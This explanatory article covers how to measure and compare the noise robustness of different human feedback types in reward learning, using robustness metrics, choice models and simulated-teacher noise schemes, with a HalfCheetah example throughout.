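# How to measure whether one type of human feedback tolerates noise better than another

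## Reward learning, feedback types and noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. A designer can write the reward function for a board game in one line, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what people want from a machine. Reward learning instead infers the function from the scores people give, the options they choose and the behaviour they demonstrate.

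People giving this feedback sometimes misclick, lose attention, or misjudge pairs that are nearly equal. Researchers call these errors noise, and studies often conclude that one type of feedback is more robust to noise than another. Checking that conclusion requires some knowledge of how feedback becomes behaviour, because errors in the feedback can shrink or grow along the way.

### From feedback to behaviour

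The example throughout is HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged robot that learns to run in a physics simulator. Its true reward is mostly its forward speed.

First, people watch the robot move and give feedback, which the experimenter collects in a dataset. A learning algorithm then fits a reward model to the dataset. This model is usually a neural network that predicts reward from the robot's observations and actions. Next, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximize the predicted reward. Finally, the experimenter runs the policy and adds up the true reward.

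*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning a reward model from human comparisons can work with modest amounts of human time. Raters compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons came close to policies trained on the true reward. Rating and training ran at the same time, so raters kept seeing new clips from the improving policy. When the team instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, one resulting agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

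Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used a fixed dataset, with 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps for most types of feedback. When every type draws on the same pool of behaviour, differences between types are less likely to come from differences in what the raters saw. But the reward model has little relevant training data when the policy's behaviour falls outside that pool.

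### Six types of feedback

A rating is a number given to a single clip. For example, a viewer watches a robot stumble forward and enters 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. In a comparison, the viewer sees two clips and picks the one in which the robot runs better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

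For a demonstration, the person produces good running instead of judging it. This is awkward when the robot's body is so unlike a human one, and studies of simulated robots usually have an expert policy, trained on the true reward, provide the demonstrations. A correction starts from a particular flawed clip. If the front leg drags, for example, the person supplies a version in which it lifts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "correction" only for changes made after the robot has finished, and "intervention" for those made while it is still moving. After an intervention, the rest of the uncorrected run never happens, so one can only estimate how it would have gone.

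A description gives information about a kind of situation rather than a single clip, such as "leaning forward with the back leg stretched is good." Some researchers use the term to mean ordinary language, whereas Metz and colleagues group similar pairs of state and action into clusters and attach to each cluster its average reward. A stop is a press of the off switch, for example when the robot is about to land on its head. Kaufmann and colleagues treat stops as a supplement to other feedback because they are rare and carry little information about what the robot should have done.

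### Fitting a reward model

Comparisons and ratings call for different mathematics. For comparisons nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) and R(B) for the true rewards summed over clips A and B. The probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)]\right)}$$

where β is the rationality coefficient. Suppose clip A is worth 12 and clip B is worth 10. With β = 1 the person picks A about 88% of the time and errs about 12% of the time. If the clips are worth 10.2 and 10, the same person errs 45% of the time. Mistakes in this model pile up on close calls, where they matter least.

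To fit the reward model, the algorithm replaces the true sums with predicted ones and adjusts the network to make the answers in the dataset as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each answer. With a predicted gap of 2 in favour of A (and β = 1), the loss is 0.13 for an answer of "A" and 2.13 for an answer of "B". The wrong answer therefore changes the network much more than the right one.

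Ratings usually go through a squared-error loss. If $v_i$ is the rating of clip i and $\hat{R}_i$ is the sum of predicted rewards over that clip, the algorithm minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v_i - \hat{R}_i\right)^2$$

With a squared-error loss on ratings, the size of a mistake matters. If the model predicts 7, a rating of 8 adds 1 to the loss and a rating of 10 adds 9. Errors that scatter evenly around the right value tend to cancel, because the squared-error fit to many ratings of similar clips is their average. The error from a rater who is always two points too generous does not cancel, although adding the same amount to every clip leaves their order unchanged. The two feedback types therefore respond differently to error even before a robot acts, and which one suffers more depends on the kind of errors people make.

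The remaining feedback types often use one of these two losses. Metz and colleagues turn a correction into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original, and a demonstration into one in which the demonstrated run is preferred to random behavior. Their descriptions include a number and use the squared-error loss.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

Borrowing losses is practical but a little ad hoc. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offered a common account. Whatever form the feedback takes, they treat it as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person tends to choose options with high reward. Because a reward function scores behaviour and not button presses or sentences, each option also needs a translation into robot behaviour, which they call the grounding function and write as ψ. When each option translates into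 a single run, the probability of choosing option c* from the set C is

$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\right)}$$

At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick any option, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the best one. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that people's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β is. When the options are two clips, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Other feedback types differ in their options and groundings.

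| Feedback type | Options open to the person | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The chosen clip |
| Demonstration | Every run the robot could make | The demonstrated run |
| Correction | Every change to the robot's posture at that moment | The original run, bent smoothly to pass through the new posture |
| Description in words | Every instruction the person could have given | All runs that fit the words, each equally likely |
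| Stop | Pressing the switch, or doing nothing | The run so far followed by standing still, or the full run |

A demonstration is a choice from a very large, implicit set of possible runs. It is informative because the person chose that run over everything else they could have shown. The size of the set also affects how often a person with a given β makes mistakes. If one of ten possible runs is worth 12 and the other nine are worth 10, a person with β = 1 demonstrates the best run only 45% of the time, but would pick it over any single rival 88% of the time. Equal coefficients can therefore produce different error rates, which is one reason comparable noise is hard to set up.

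Numerical ratings fit the scheme poorly. Jeon and colleagues cover reward and punishment but not a scale from 1 to 10. They treat reward and punishment as a two-valued signal, in which the person compares what the robot did with what the person expected it to do. Metz and colleagues add a rating scale by treating the possible numbers as the options and grounding every number in the rated clip. All the options then have the same reward, so the formula makes a 2 exactly as likely as a 9, whatever the value of β. A rationality coefficient for ratings therefore needs a further assumption about how people turn reward into numbers. Metz and colleagues also write β for the amount of noise they inject, so a higher β means fewer errors in one part of their paper and more errors in another.

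### Simulated teachers

Most experiments on noisy feedback replace people with a simulated teacher, a program that computes its answers from a known true reward, with errors added on purpose. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, gives two reasons. People answer too slowly for testing many algorithms, and nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check whether the trained policy satisfies it. A simulated teacher removes both problems and also lets the experimenter vary the errors while keeping everything else fixed.

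The teacher used by Lee and colleagues sums the true reward over each of two clips and samples a preference from the Bradley-Terry model. It can then flip the answer with a fixed probability, which is one of several available error patterns. They found that two leading algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct but often poorly when the teacher could give wrong ones. They scored each policy by dividing its return by that of a policy trained on the true reward. A slightly stricter version, the normalised return, also gives a random policy a score of zero. If the returns are 200 for the random policy, 5,200 for the policy trained on the true reward and 3,700 for the policy under test, the normalised return is (3,700 − 200) / (5,200 − 200) = 0.70.

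Simulating other types of feedback requires more design choices. Metz and colleagues generate ratings by dividing the range of clip returns into ten equal bins. For demonstrations and corrections, they run expert policies from the original clip's starting point and keep the result only if it beats the original. They acknowledge that these experts may not be optimal. "Error-free" is therefore a weaker standard for demonstrations than for ratings, so the feedback types do not start from quite the same baseline.

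Real people also don't behave like a simulated teacher with a higher error rate. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as efficient as error-free synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task with a four-legged robot, where the human answers worked better. The instructions for that task had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

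In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model on the assumption that a rater has a 10% chance of answering at random. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this amounts to about 5% wrong labels on clear-cut pairs. The assumption limits the damage from a stray answer. For example, a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 10 adds about 3 to the loss instead of about 10. Their synthetic teacher made no mistakes, so Metz and colleagues are wrong to describe the setup as a simulation that switches 10% of labels.

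### Where chance enters

Repeating the same experiment gives different results because the feedback, the reward model and the policy all involve chance. Chance decides which clips end up in the dataset and which answers are wrong. The reward model's network starts from random weights and trains on the data in random order. The policy also starts from random weights, and it explores by trying random actions. Two policies trained on the same reward model can therefore behave very differently, with one galloping and the other sliding along on its back.

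A seed is the number that fixes these random choices in a run. Repeating an experiment with different seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance, provided the seed controls every source of chance and not just the last one. For this reason, Metz and colleagues generated five separate feedback datasets and averaged over five seeds. Lee and colleagues used ten runs. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each synthetic condition on the robot tasks but did only one with human raters, so they have no measure of how much chance affected their human results.

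Researchers usually display such runs as learning curves, which plot performance against training steps or the amount of feedback. The curve for one seed is jagged, so studies tend to draw the average over seeds with a shaded band around it. The meaning of the band varies between studies. Lee and colleagues shade one standard deviation, while Metz and colleagues shade the full range from the worst run to the best.

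### The practical question

Someone with a budget for human feedback has to decide which type to request, knowing that people will sometimes get it wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the best type can depend on the task, the user and the agent, and may change during training, so general advice is of limited use. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best to request early, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

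Neither finding shows what happens when the error rate rises. The feedback type that performs best with perfect answers may lose its lead when people make mistakes, and a type that noise barely affects may perform poorly even without noise. To choose between ratings and comparisons for the running robot, one would want to train policies on each with few errors and with many, using comparable error levels for both. One would then score the policies on the true reward, with enough repeated runs to tell whether a difference in the damage caused by noise is real or due to the random seeds.

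## What "more robust to noise" can mean

The experiment with the running robot would produce a handful of average scores. There are several ways to calculate from these scores which feedback type is "more robust", and they often give different answers.

It helps to write the score as a function of everything that affects it:

$$J(f, \eta, n, \ell, e)$$

The normalised return J, averaged over many seeds, depends on the feedback type f, the noise level η, the amount of feedback n, the learner ℓ (the algorithm that fits the reward model and trains the policy) and the environment e. A degradation curve plots J against η with the other four fixed. A robustness claim is a comparison of two such curves, one for each feedback type, and it holds only for the n, ℓ and e used in the experiment.

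The effect of noise depends on the amount of feedback, which is easy to overlook. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested an algorithm that learns from comparisons, discards labels that look wrong and reverses the ones that look most wrong. On a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, the algorithm's return fell from 909 at an error rate of 10% to 493 at 30%. With 1,000 comparisons, the return at 30% was 741. In their main experiments, the researchers gave every algorithm at least twice as much feedback at the higher error rates. A line through those results therefore falls more slowly than a true degradation curve would, because the extra feedback makes up for part of the damage.

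Noise tolerance also depends on the learning algorithm. On a button-pressing task, when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the success rate of PEBBLE, an older algorithm, fell from 93% to 22%, while that of RIME fell from nearly 100% to 80%. Both algorithms got twice as much feedback at the higher error rate. Someone who had tested only PEBBLE might have concluded that comparisons do not tolerate noise.

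Which feedback type tolerates noise better can also depend on the environment. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that infers one reward function from several feedback types, and also tested each type alone in small grid worlds. Under heavy corruption, comparisons kept 79% of their noiseless score in a world with a cliff, while demonstrations kept 19%. In a world with a trap, comparisons kept 55% and demonstrations 93%. The learner still modelled the teacher as nearly rational when the simulated teacher was choosing between clips almost at random, so these losses also include the effect of a wrong assumption about the noise.

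### Wrong feedback and changed environments

In this literature, "robust" can also mean that a reward model still works after the environment changes, and Baur and colleagues use the word in both senses. In a separate test, they learned the reward from ordinary feedback, then changed the environment and trained new policies on the old reward model. For example, they strengthened gravity and wind in a lunar-landing simulator, and the reward models learned from demonstrations still worked well.

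Demonstrations did much worse when the team corrupted the feedback itself. After the team corrupted the demonstrations, even a learner with all four feedback types kept only 38% and 50% of its score in two of the three grid worlds. It kept at least 90% when they corrupted any other single type. The tasks differ, so the two results are not directly comparable, but a careless reader could cite the paper for or against the robustness of demonstrations. The lunar-landing test changes e between learning the reward and training the policy but keeps η fixed, so only the corruption test measures tolerance of noisy feedback.

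### Five measures on one pair of curves

Take two invented feedback types, with everything except the type and the noise level held fixed. Assume also that a given noise level is equally severe for both, which is hard to arrange in practice. Their normalised returns are:

| | Noise 0 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Type B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Five measures are common, and two of them have more than one version. The thresholds and areas below are calculated using straight lines between the measured points.

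| Measure | Definition | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance at noise 0.5 | J(0.5) | 0.60 | 0.54 | A |
| Absolute loss at noise 0.5 | J(0) − J(0.5) | 0.30 | 0.06 | B |
| Share retained at noise 0.5 | J(0.5) / J(0) | 67% | 90% | B |
| Noise tolerance threshold, bar of 0.5 | Noise level at which J falls below 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | A |
| Noise tolerance threshold, bar of 0.4 | Noise level at which J falls below 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.89 | B |
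| Area under the curve | Integral of J from noise 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | A |
| Area divided by the noiseless score | Area / J(0) | 0.67 | 0.85 | B |

A paper could report any one of these rows truthfully and call the winner more robust.

The share of return retained under noise is informative only if zero is a meaningful baseline. Suppose a random policy earns a raw return of 3,000 in some environment, because the robot collects reward for staying upright, and a policy trained on the true reward earns 5,000. If noise lowers type A's raw return from 4,800 to 4,200, type A retains 88% of it. Normalised return sets the random policy to 0 and the policy trained on the true reward to 1, so the same drop is from 0.9 to 0.6, and type A retains 67%.

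The area depends on the range of noise levels. From 0 to 0.5, type A averages 0.75 and type B averages 0.57, but from 0.5 to 1 both average 0.45. Cheng and colleagues report something close to an area when they average each algorithm's score over five error rates. This is compact, but it gives every error rate the same weight, whether or not real people are equally likely to produce each one.

We can compare two feedback types without making any of these choices when one curve dominates, meaning it lies above the other at every noise level. Neither curve dominates here, because they cross at a noise level of 0.75. If A scored 0.40 at noise 1 instead of 0.30, it would dominate B. It would then beat B on area and on the threshold for any fixed bar that both types clear without noise, but it would still lose 0.50 to noise while B lost 0.24. A feedback type can therefore be the better choice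 at every noise level and still be more sensitive to noise.

### Setting the bar for a threshold

The noise tolerance threshold is the noise level at which a feedback type stops working. It is attractive because it sounds like an engineering specification. It differs from a threshold on a learning curve, which marks when training reaches a target.

In the example, the winner depends on the bar. The curves cross at a score of 0.45, so any bar between 0.45 and 0.60 favours A, and any bar between 0.36 and 0.45 favours B. With a bar above 0.60, B fails even without noise. Some people set the bar relative to each type's own noiseless score. At 80% of that score, A's threshold is 0.30 and B's is 0.67, which favours B. A bar chosen after seeing the curves is very weak evidence, because it could have been picked to favour either type.

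*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) puts the highest error rate an ideal classifier can tolerate at (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of labels and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. That limit is 99.9% for a thousand labels and 50% for a comparison, which has two possible answers. Real learners with limited data fail at error rates well below the limit. With 10,000 comparisons, RIME's success rate at pressing the button was 99.9% at an error rate of 10%, 92.2% at 20% and 38.8% at 30%. If the threshold is the error rate at which success falls to 50%, it is about 28%. With 20,000 comparisons, success was still 80% at an error rate of 30%, so the threshold is above the tested range.

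Some theoretical work treats tolerance as a yes-or-no property. *The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (2022) calls training noise tolerant if the best classifier for noisy labels makes mistakes exactly as often as the best one for clean labels. A sufficient condition is that the losses for all possible labels sum to a constant, provided the noise stays below the tipping point. If the model gives clip A a probability p, the absolute error is 1 − p when the label is "A" and p when it is "B". These sum to 1 for every p, so absolute error meets the condition. The usual Bradley-Terry loss does not, because its two values sum to 1.39 when the model is undecided and to about 2.25 when it predicts a gap of 2.

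But the guarantee concerns the best possible classifier, and training may not find it. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) reports that accuracy in a medical image experiment fell from 78.5% to 48.8% when training with absolute error and 10% wrong labels. A method with a mathematical proof of tolerance therefore still needs a degradation curve.

### "Loses less to noise" is an interaction

People who call B more robust usually mean that B loses less to noise than A does. This is a claim about an interaction, and one can write it as a difference of differences:

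$$\Delta(\eta) = \left[J(A,0) - J(A,\eta)\right] - \left[J(B,0) - J(B,\eta)\right]$$

At noise 0.5, this is (0.90 − 0.60) − (0.60 − 0.54) = 0.24, which is also how much noise shrinks A's lead, from 0.30 to 0.06.

The calculation needs all four averages, so a study that uses only noisy feedback is not enough. Finding a clear drop for A but not for B does not show that B is more robust, because there may have been too few runs to detect a drop for B. Chance affects all four averages, so estimating the interaction takes more seeds than comparing two types at a single noise level.

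The direction of an interaction can also depend on the units used. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulate a company whose mentoring programme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff. It is correct to say both that the programme works better for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) and that it works better for remote staff as a relative reduction (76% against 30%).

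The same thing can happen to the robot. Suppose it has to finish a course, and its chance of finishing rises steeply from almost 0 to almost 1 around a normalised return of 0.57. When the noise level rises from 0 to 0.5, the robot trained on type A still finishes, with a return of 0.60, but the one trained on type B drops to 0.54 and usually doesn't. The noise therefore reduces B's completion rate more, even though it reduces A's return more.

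*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) warns psychologists about this problem. An interaction is removable if a change of scale that keeps all scores in the same order can make it disappear. The interaction seen when noise rises from 0 to 0.5 is removable. The one seen when noise rises from 0 to 1 is not, because A falls from 0.90 to 0.30, a range that contains B's entire fall from 0.60 to 0.36. A therefore loses more than B on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

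A quick check is to find the smallest of the three effects in the two-by-two design, which is always uninterpretable according to *Buy three but get only two*. Between noise 0 and 0.5, type A averages 0.18 more than type B, and noiseless feedback averages 0.18 more than noisy feedback. The interaction, halved to make it comparable with the other two effects, is 0.12. It is the smallest, so its direction depends on the scale. Between noise 0 and 1, the difference between types is 0.12, the difference between noise levels is 0.42, and the halved interaction is 0.18. The interaction now passes this check, but the claim that A is better on average is doubtful because the difference between types is the smallest effect.

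### Floors and ceilings

Absolute loss can make a useless type of feedback look perfectly robust. If a robot learns nothing from the feedback, its policy scores 0 with or without noise, so its absolute loss is zero. *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* (Sáez, Luengo and Herrera, 2015) raises the same objection to the relative loss of accuracy, which is 1 minus the share of accuracy retained under noise. A classifier that guesses between two equally common classes is right 50% of the time at every noise level, so it looks more robust than a good classifier whose accuracy drops slightly.

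A floor effect occurs when performance can hardly fall because it starts near the lowest level that the setup produces. This probably explains the odd result in the world with a trap. On a scale where 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, corruption took comparisons from 78.3 to 43.0 and demonstrations from 46.5 to 43.0. Demonstrations retained a larger share of their score only because they started lower. Stops scored 46.1 both before and after corruption, with no variation over ten corrupted runs, which suggests that the robot had settled into the same mediocre behaviour every time. The floor is not absolute, since corrupted ratings fell to 35.5.

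Metz and colleagues may have encountered a milder version of this problem. They measured how closely each learned reward function correlated with the true one and found that noise affected demonstrations less than ratings or comparisons, but demonstrations also started with a lower correlation.

Sáez and colleagues propose the equalized loss of accuracy as a fix. It divides the noisy score's distance from a perfect score by the noiseless score, and lower values are better. In the example with types A and B, this gives 0.44 for A and 0.77 for B at noise 0.5, which seems reasonable. At noise 1 it gives 0.78 and 1.07, so A still has the better value, although B now has the higher return. Combining two questions in one number hides the trade-off between them.

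It is better to report the noiseless score next to every loss. Where the budget allows, one can also give the weaker type more feedback until both types have the same noiseless score. Performance, absolute loss and share retained then all give the same winner at any given noise level. The drawback is that this compares unequal amounts of feedback, but the amounts were already unequal in the grid worlds of Baur and colleagues, where the learner had one demonstration and 64 comparisons.

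A ceiling effect is the opposite problem. When Cheng and colleagues tried four other simulated teachers on the button-pressing task, some of them imperfect, all three algorithms succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Those results can't be used to rank the algorithms, though RIME and PEBBLE performed very differently on the same task at an error rate of 30%. A ceiling can also be well below a perfect score. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* attributes nearly flat curves to a ceiling on an image task where most methods reached only about 80% accuracy. A harder task, less feedback or more noise will usually bring the curves below the ceiling.

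### Curves that rise

Noise sometimes seems to help. Metz and colleagues found that moderate noise could improve the trained policy, especially with corrections, even as it made the reward model less accurate. They suggest that noise mostly affects near-ties, so the model learns mainly from pairs with a clear difference. This is plausible but untested. Chance can also produce an apparent gain. On a four-legged walking task, PEBBLE averaged a return of 620 with an error-free teacher and 743 with one that called close pairs equal. Each average comes from five runs, with standard deviations of 194 and 107, so the 20% difference could easily be luck.

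When the score rises with noise, the absolute loss becomes negative and the share retained exceeds 100%. Sáez and colleagues point out that this happens most often to methods with a poor noiseless score, so it is a bad sign more often than a good one. The threshold becomes ambiguous if the curve dips below the bar and then rises above it again. Taking the first crossing is the cautious choice, because an experimenter who doesn't know the exact noise level can't be sure it falls where the score has recovered. Measurements at only two noise levels can't reveal such a dip, and even with three, much of the curve is straight-line interpolation.

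### Matching the measure to the decision

If one feedback type's curve dominates, that type is the better choice at every noise level. Otherwise, the choice depends on what the buyer of the feedback knows about the noise.

Someone who has measured how often their raters make mistakes should compare performance at that noise level and ignore how much noise has lowered each type's performance. Someone unsure of the noise level should average performance across levels, weighting each by how likely it is. The plain area weights all levels equally. In the example, A leads by 0.06 at noise 0.5 and B leads by 0.06 at noise 1, so if those are the only two possibilities, A is the better choice whenever noise 0.5 is more likely. Someone who needs performance to meet a minimum standard should use the threshold, with the bar set at that standard.

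The absolute loss helps decide whether to pay for cleaner feedback, for instance by training the raters or having two people label each pair. Removing all the noise at level 0.5 would gain 0.30 for type A and only 0.06 for type B. Type A is therefore the one worth cleaning up, even though it is less robust, and once cleaned it would also be the better type by a wide margin.

The share retained has fewer practical uses. It can help predict performance on a new task with a different noiseless score, but only if noise lowers scores by the same proportion across tasks, which researchers would first have to check on several tasks. To support a general claim that one feedback type loses less to noise, they would need to estimate the interaction between feedback type and noise, on a scale chosen before the experiment.

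## Setting comparable noise levels for different feedback types

In the example with types A and B, we assumed that a noise level of 0.5 was equally severe for both. In a real experiment, the experimenter has to define "equally severe". A flipped comparison, a rating that is two points too high and a clumsy demonstration have no natural common unit. The choice of unit matters, because an experimenter who corrupts ratings mildly and comparisons heavily will find that ratings are robust.

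To make noise levels comparable across feedback types, researchers could equalise the error rate, the disturbance of the underlying reward, the rationality coefficient, the information in each answer or the human time spent. They could also give each feedback type the errors that people actually make with it. Each of these methods suits some purposes and fails for others.

### Equal error rates

The simplest approach is to make the same share of answers wrong for every feedback type. This is easy to explain, and for comparisons the error rate is easy to measure whenever a true reward is available.

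The error rate works less well as a measure of noise for ratings. Suppose a rater's errors have a standard deviation of two points on a ten-point scale. If every rating that isn't exactly right counts as an error, this rater is wrong about 80% of the time, though many of the errors are near misses that largely average out. One could instead count how often two ratings put a pair of clips in the wrong order. This rate can be set directly against the error rate for pairwise comparisons, but it doesn't reflect how far apart the ratings are, and it needs a rule for ties.

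The error rate means very little for demonstrations, because hardly any human demonstration is optimal and so nearly all of them contain errors. An experimenter can replace 10% of the demonstrations with bad ones, but has to decide how bad to make them, which can range from a robot stepping slightly late to one falling over.

Error rates are also misleading as a measure of difficulty, because going from 30% to 40% does far more damage than going from 0% to 10%. To see why, suppose that a teacher flips each comparison with probability e, whatever the clips show. Count an answer of "A" as +1 and an answer of "B" as −1, and let m be the average answer to some pair without flips. With flips, the average becomes

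$$(1-e)\,m + e\,(-m) = (1-2e)\,m$$

The signal is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e. The scatter of individual answers stays about the same, at least for close pairs, where answers already vary a lot. Averaging n answers divides the scatter by √n, so recovering the original precision takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers.

| Error rate | Data needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
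| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

The multiplier is higher than in the table for clear-cut pairs, because error-free answers to them hardly vary. For example, if people would pick A 88% of the time without flips, a 10% flip rate requires 2.3 times as much data, not 1.6 times.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments fit this rule fairly well. Under the rule, going from 10% to 20% errors takes 1.8 times as much data, so doubling the data should be enough. On their simulated walking task, 1,000 comparisons with 20% errors gave a return of 894, against 909 for 500 comparisons with 10% errors. On a task with a four-legged robot, the corresponding returns were 477 and 484.

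Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% should require four times as much data, and doubling the data on the four-legged task indeed gave only 301. On a hammering task, the team used four times as many comparisons at 30% error and got a success rate of 58.5%, compared with 46.5% at 10% error and 1.8% at 30% error without the extra data. These results match the prediction only roughly, since the standard deviations are large (over 40 percentage points for the two higher success rates) and the algorithm filters its labels.

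### Equal disturbance of the underlying reward

Another approach is to add random error to the return the teacher perceives for each clip, instead of corrupting the teacher's answers. The teacher then answers honestly from these noisy returns. The experimenter can use the same amount of error for ratings and comparisons, and the error resembles a person misjudging a clip. Misclicks are a different kind of error, because they can happen even when the right answer is obvious.

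One can calculate how many comparisons this flips. Suppose clip A's return is higher than clip B's by a gap g, and each return receives an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s. The variances of the two errors add up, so their difference has a standard deviation of s√2. The teacher picks the wrong clip when this difference outweighs the gap, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

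where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It is convenient to express both g and s as shares of the range, the distance between the lowest and highest returns in the dataset. With s at half the range, the flip probability is about 44% for a gap of a tenth of the range and 24% for a gap of half the range.

The table gives the same calculation for three values of s. The rating column assumes a scale that divides the range into ten equal bins, and the last column assumes randomly chosen pairs of clips whose returns are spread evenly over the range.

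| s, as a share of the range | Standard deviation of rating errors | Flips at a gap of 0.1 | Flips at a gap of 0.5 | Flips over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.25 points | 29% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 2 points | 36% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 44% | 24% | 33% |

On this scale, a rater who is typically off by two points is as noisy as a person who gets 19% of comparisons wrong. But the conversion depends on the clips. A dataset with more close pairs would have a higher error rate for the same s, so an error rate from one dataset does not apply to another.

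### The noise scheme of Metz and colleagues

Metz and colleagues use this approach for most of their feedback types. A single noise level, written here as η, controls the errors in all of them.

For ratings, they draw a new value from a Gaussian distribution centred on the original rating, with a standard deviation of 10η points. They truncate the distribution at 1 and 10, which means that values outside the scale cannot occur. (A formula in the main text truncates the error itself to between 1 and 10, which would raise every rating. The appendix describes the sensible version.)

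For comparisons, they add noise to each clip's return, with a standard deviation of η times the range and again with truncation, then label each pair by the noisy returns. They treat corrections the same way, so a corrected clip can rank below the original. For descriptions, they add noise to the average reward of each cluster of states and actions, in proportion to the range of rewards across clusters.

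Demonstrations need a different method because the person giving one doesn't report a return. Metz and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the states and actions in the recorded demonstration. They scale this noise to the standard deviation of each quantity in the dataset, whereas for the other feedback types they scale it to the range. If a quantity is spread evenly, its standard deviation is 29% of its range, so the same η produces less noise relative to the range.

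A more serious problem is that Metz and colleagues do not rerun the simulator after disturbing the actions. When a real demonstrator makes the robot put its foot down in the wrong place, the robot stumbles, and the rest of its movement changes. In the disturbed recording, the robot carries on as before with some jitter, and its positions may no longer follow from its actions. The training label doesn't change either, since the demonstration still counts as better than random behaviour. They acknowledge this simplification, but it means that a given η is not equally severe for demonstrations and comparisons, which weakens any ranking of the two by noise tolerance.

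A better method would be to add noise to the expert's actions while the simulator is running and measure the loss in true return. One could then raise the noise until the average loss is, say, 0.2 of the range, and test the resulting demonstrations against ratings and comparisons at s = 0.2. The match would still be imperfect, because noise in the actions nearly always lowers a demonstration's return, while a noisy rating can be too high or too low.

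### What truncation does to the scale

Metz and colleagues warn that truncation weakens the noise. They estimate that a truncated Gaussian needs about four times the standard deviation of an untruncated one to disturb the values by the same amount. Their η = 0.5 would then correspond to s = 0.125, and the flip probabilities for the two gaps would be 29% and 0.2% instead of 44% and 24%.

This conversion is unreliable. Their estimate comes from what they call a brief analysis of some of their data, and no single factor can be right at every noise level. For a return in the middle of the range, the factor is 1.0 when η = 0.1, because the limits are too far away to matter. It is about 1.9 when η = 0.5 and reaches four only when η is just above 1.

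The conversion also concerns the size of the disturbance, which does not reliably predict the number of flips. Truncation leaves high returns more room to fall and low returns more room to rise, so the noise pulls both towards the middle. At η = 0.5, two clips with returns of 0.25 and 0.75 have average disturbed returns of about 0.43 and 0.57. The gap between them shrinks from 0.50 to 0.14, and the teacher gets the pair wrong about 35% of the time, compared with about 47% for clips at 0.45 and 0.55. Truncated noise therefore flips more of these comparisons than ordinary noise with the same standard deviation, even though it disturbs the returns less.

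An attempt to replicate the experiment with ordinary noise at a quarter of the strength would produce far fewer wrong labels. Counting the flipped labels in the finished dataset is safer, takes seconds, and requires no training.

### Equal rationality coefficients

The rationality coefficient β appears in the choice model for every feedback type, so it looks like a common scale for noise. For comparisons, it is nearly equivalent to the previous scale, because Gaussian errors with standard deviation s produce almost the same choices as a Bradley-Terry teacher with β = 1.2/s. If the range is 1, s = 0.5 corresponds to β = 2.4.

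But β depends on the units of reward. If a designer doubles all the rewards, the same behaviour corresponds to half the β. β also depends on what counts as a choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) models a comparison as one choice between two clips, but a demonstration as a separate choice of action at every step. Small errors accumulate over these steps, so a demonstrator who picks the right action 95% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake only 8% of the time.

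Baur and colleagues use a separate model of the person, with its own noise parameters, for each feedback type. For their corruption test on grid worlds, the table shows the values that the learner assumed and those that the corrupted teacher actually used.

| Feedback type | Noise parameter | Learner assumes | Corrupted teacher uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | β, applied to the difference in average reward per step | 5 | 0.01 |
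| Demonstration | β, applied to the long-run value of each action | 10 | 0.1 |
| Rating | Standard deviation of extra error in the perceived quality of a clip | 0 | 2 |
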